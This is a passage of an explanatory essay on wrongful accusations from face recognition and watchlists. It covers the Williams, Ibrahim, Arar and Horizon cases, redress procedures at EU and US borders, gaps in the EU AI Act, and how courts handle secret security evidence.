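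In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of shoplifting after a false face match and a line-up, and held him for about 30 hours. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone solely on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one, according to ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. It adds that they may not hold such a line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence. According to Acker and O'Hara's *Williams v.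 City of Detroit* (2023), the city must audit every case since February 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

On the published facts, the line-up rule would have stopped the arrests of Dillon and Richardson. But it binds only one city, and Williams waited more than four years for it. While he waited, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after another false match and another line-up. Publicity alone had not fixed the problem, as Williams's case had been in the national news since 2020.

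The ACLU's 15 cases are a minimum. Richardson and Osorio both had proof that they were at work in another state. A person who was at home asleep would find it much harder to clear his name, and might accept a plea bargain and never be counted. The 15 cases also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published the total number of arrests that followed face searches.

### Why security cases stay out of sight

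Unlike a criminal defendant, someone on a watchlist gets no charge, lawyer or court date, and journalists have no case file to read if the accusation proves wrong. He may notice only that officers question him at every airport, and the agency will usually neither confirm nor deny that he is on a list. The public therefore may not know whether wrongful accusations in national security are rare or common.

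Nicole Cleland's case shows how little an outsider can establish. She was observing immigration enforcement near Minneapolis on 10 January 2026 when, by her account, a Border Patrol agent stopped her car, called her by name and said face recognition had identified her. Three days later she lost her membership of Global Entry and TSA PreCheck, two US programmes that give approved travellers faster airport checks. She alleges retaliation, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI.

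The order of events is suspicious, but nobody has published evidence that the first caused the second. The agent's use of face recognition is also unconfirmed, since he could have got her name from her number plate. If he did use it, the software identified her correctly, and the question is whether the government punished her for something lawful. Cleland at least knew she had lost something, but if an agency had instead added a note to her file, she might never have found out.

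Two older cases became public because the people affected fought for years and, in one case, a government ordered an inquiry. Neither involved modern AI, but both show what happens when an agency tries to correct a false record.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the form

In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked him to tick the watchlists on which she should *not* appear. He read it the other way round and so put her on the no-fly list. On 2 January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her, although she was in a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. Officials let her fly to Malaysia the next day, and the State Department revoked her student visa later that month.

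Ibrahim asked the government to correct its records. About a year later she received a letter that did not say whether she had been on a list. She sued in 2006. In 2009 the State Department refused her a new visa, and a consular officer wrote "Terrorist" on the refusal. The FBI agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. The government had already conceded that she posed no threat, but it had fought the case for almost eight years, partly by claiming that the evidence was a state secret.

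In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to search its databases and remove every trace of the mistake that had put Ibrahim on the no-fly list. Taking her off that list had not been enough, because watchlist entries pass automatically into other systems. If six databases hold copies and each correction succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that at least one false copy remains is about one in four. Parts of the ruling released later showed that the government had also kept Ibrahim on its main watchlist under a secret exception to its own rule requiring reasonable suspicion.

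A wrongly ticked box is one of the simplest errors a record can contain, and one look at the form would have revealed it, yet it took nearly nine years to come out. A backdoor in a matching model would be much harder to find, and no agent could recognise the mistake by rereading a form he had filled in.

### Maher Arar and the limits of one country's correction

American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, while he was changing planes in New York in September 2002. They sent him by way of Jordan to Syria, where he spent almost a year in prison and interrogators tortured him.

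A Canadian judicial inquiry under Dennis O'Connor reported in 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had described Arar and his wife to US border authorities as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The police had no basis for this description. They had become interested in Arar after he met a man they were investigating. They also gave the Americans their investigation files without the usual conditions on their use. O'Connor concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on this information, and that there was no evidence that Arar had committed an offence or threatened Canada's security.

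Canada apologised to Arar in 2007 and paid him C$10.5 million. The United States refused to take him off its watchlist, and its courts dismissed his lawsuit without deciding whether officials had treated him unlawfully. A government can correct its own records and publicly clear someone's name, but it can't make another government delete its copy. The same limit applies to any system whose matches are shared across borders. If the visitor from the boarding gate gets his American overstay record corrected, he can't know which other countries received the old version.

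### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in local British post offices were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself and treated the shortfalls that Horizon showed in branch accounts as proof of dishonesty. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause such shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions at once in 2024.

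Horizon was ordinary software with accidental faults, and the law made them hard to challenge. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed this in 1999, partly because proving it for every computer had become a burden. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer works unless the defendant produces some evidence that it doesn't. Defendants could see their own accounts but not the error logs, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Many also recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble with the system, so they could not spot a pattern of faults.

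The Ministry of Justice began work on changing the presumption with a call for evidence in January 2025. Restoring the old rule would let anyone charged with drink-driving demand proof that the breathalyser worked. A narrower reform could keep the presumption for simple, well-tested devices and make prosecutors disclose the known faults and error logs of complex software.

Proof that AI software had no faults would tell a jury almost nothing. A face search that returns 20 wrong candidates is working properly, because it is designed to return the 20 closest faces. The defendant needs to know how often such a search using a similarly poor photograph ranks an innocent person first.

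### Correcting a border record

EU border law contains a presumption much like the one in the Horizon trials. If the Entry/Exit System (EES) has no record of a traveller's departure, officials may presume that he overstayed. He can rebut this with credible evidence, such as tickets or proof that he was elsewhere. This protects a careful traveller, but he has to have kept proof such as a boarding pass from a flight several months earlier, and the officer has to be willing to look at it.

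Travellers can also ask any member state to correct or complete their EES file. The authorities have 45 days to reply, and if they refuse, they must give reasons that the traveller can challenge before a regulator or a court. A traveller with a flight in three weeks may therefore get the answer too late, and the procedure does not help someone who first learns of the mistake at the passport desk.

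In the United States, travellers can apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. It works best for people whose names resemble a name on a list. If DHS accepts that an applicant is not the listed person, he can add a redress number to his bookings, which helps the screening system tell the two apart. DHS has said that only about 2% of applicants have any connection to the terrorist watchlist, so a redress number probably solves most of the problems people bring to the program.

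The redress process does much less for someone whom an agency has listed by mistake. Since 2015, American citizens and permanent residents who cannot board a plane have been able to learn whether they are on the no-fly list, and they sometimes get an unclassified summary of the reasons. Foreigners get a letter that neither confirms nor denies that they are listed. A Malaysian student listed through the same mistake today would still receive much the same letter as Ibrahim did.

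The government can take someone off the No Fly List just before a court examines why he was on it. It removed Yonas Fikre, an American, in 2016 and argued that this made his lawsuit moot. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let him continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act aims to prevent wrongful accusations rather than correct them. It classes most remote face recognition, and several kinds of AI for migration and border control, as high-risk. Suppliers must test these systems, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, two trained people must separately confirm it. Police who search stored images for a suspect may not make a decision that harms him legally based only on the system's output. In many cases the person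 affected can also demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

Each of these protections has gaps. The two-person check does not apply to police, migration, asylum or border authorities if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and they are the most likely to make such identifications. The check also does not cover verification, so one officer is enough when EES compares a traveller with his own file, and no second person would have had to look at the screen in Cluj-Napoca.

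The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a police force and an intelligence service could run identical software under different rules. Police who use it to pick out a man at a demonstration have to follow the Act, but an intelligence service doing the same for its own purposes does not. The man will rarely know which of them put his name on a list. EU countries insisted on the exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to them. They have their own laws and oversight bodies for intelligence services, so some protection remains, but it varies from one country to another.

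The Act's main duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original 2024 Act gave AI in the EU's large migration and security databases, including EES, until the end of 2030 to comply. Suppliers had asked for more time because the technical standards were late, and the rules would not protect anyone if nobody knew how to follow them. But a traveller who meets a faulty system in 2027 will have to rely on older law, mainly data protection and the right to go to court.

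### Secret evidence

Governments have good reasons not to tell people what is in their security files. Confirming that a man is on a watchlist would warn him to change his phone or use a courier. Nor can an agency reassure only the people who are not on the list, because anyone it refused to answer would then know he was on it. Releasing a report of a conversation between three people would identify the informant to the other two. Foreign services may also stop sharing intelligence with a country whose courts publish it.

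AI gives agencies another reason to keep their methods secret. If the NSA had told Pakistani phone users which habits raised their SKYNET scores, real couriers could have avoided those habits. An agency that publishes its threshold or the weaknesses of its face matcher may help people avoid detection.

Secrecy protects informants, but it also hides mistakes, and the officials who made them often help decide what to withhold. In the leading American case, decided in 1953, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, though no judge had read the report. One victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. The families accused the government of fraud, but a later court rejected the claim, holding that the report might have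 been sensitive at the time. Even so, a judge who had read it in private could have weighed its sensitivity against the widows' claim.

Britain has tried a compromise since the late 1990s. In some security cases a government law officer, normally the Attorney General, appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person concerned. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. Suppose that, according to a secret report, the visitor from the boarding gate was in Istanbul on 3 March. He has a hotel receipt from Lisbon for that night, but he doesn't know that the date matters, and the advocate can't ask him where he was.

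In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people facing detention or strict controls on their movement must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. The government must then choose between revealing the essential point and giving up that part of its case. Disclosure brings back some of the risk to informants, but the choice at least forces the government to decide whether a piece of evidence is worth it.

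An advocate skilled at questioning an informant's motives may not know what to ask about a face match. He would need a technical expert with a security clearance, the photograph officials used for the search, the other possible matches the software returned, the software version and its error rate on similar pictures. Little of this would expose an informant. An agency could often admit that an accusation began with a face match without revealing where the photograph came from, and the accused could then offer a fingerprint for comparison.

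People who don't know they have been accused can't challenge the accusation, so someone else has to look for errors. An inspector with clearance could take a random sample of 500 watchlist entries each year, trace each one to its original evidence and check that every copy agrees. If 2% of entries were wrong, the sample would contain about ten wrong entries, enough to show that there was a problem. The inspection would not clear the many other people with wrong entries outside the sample.
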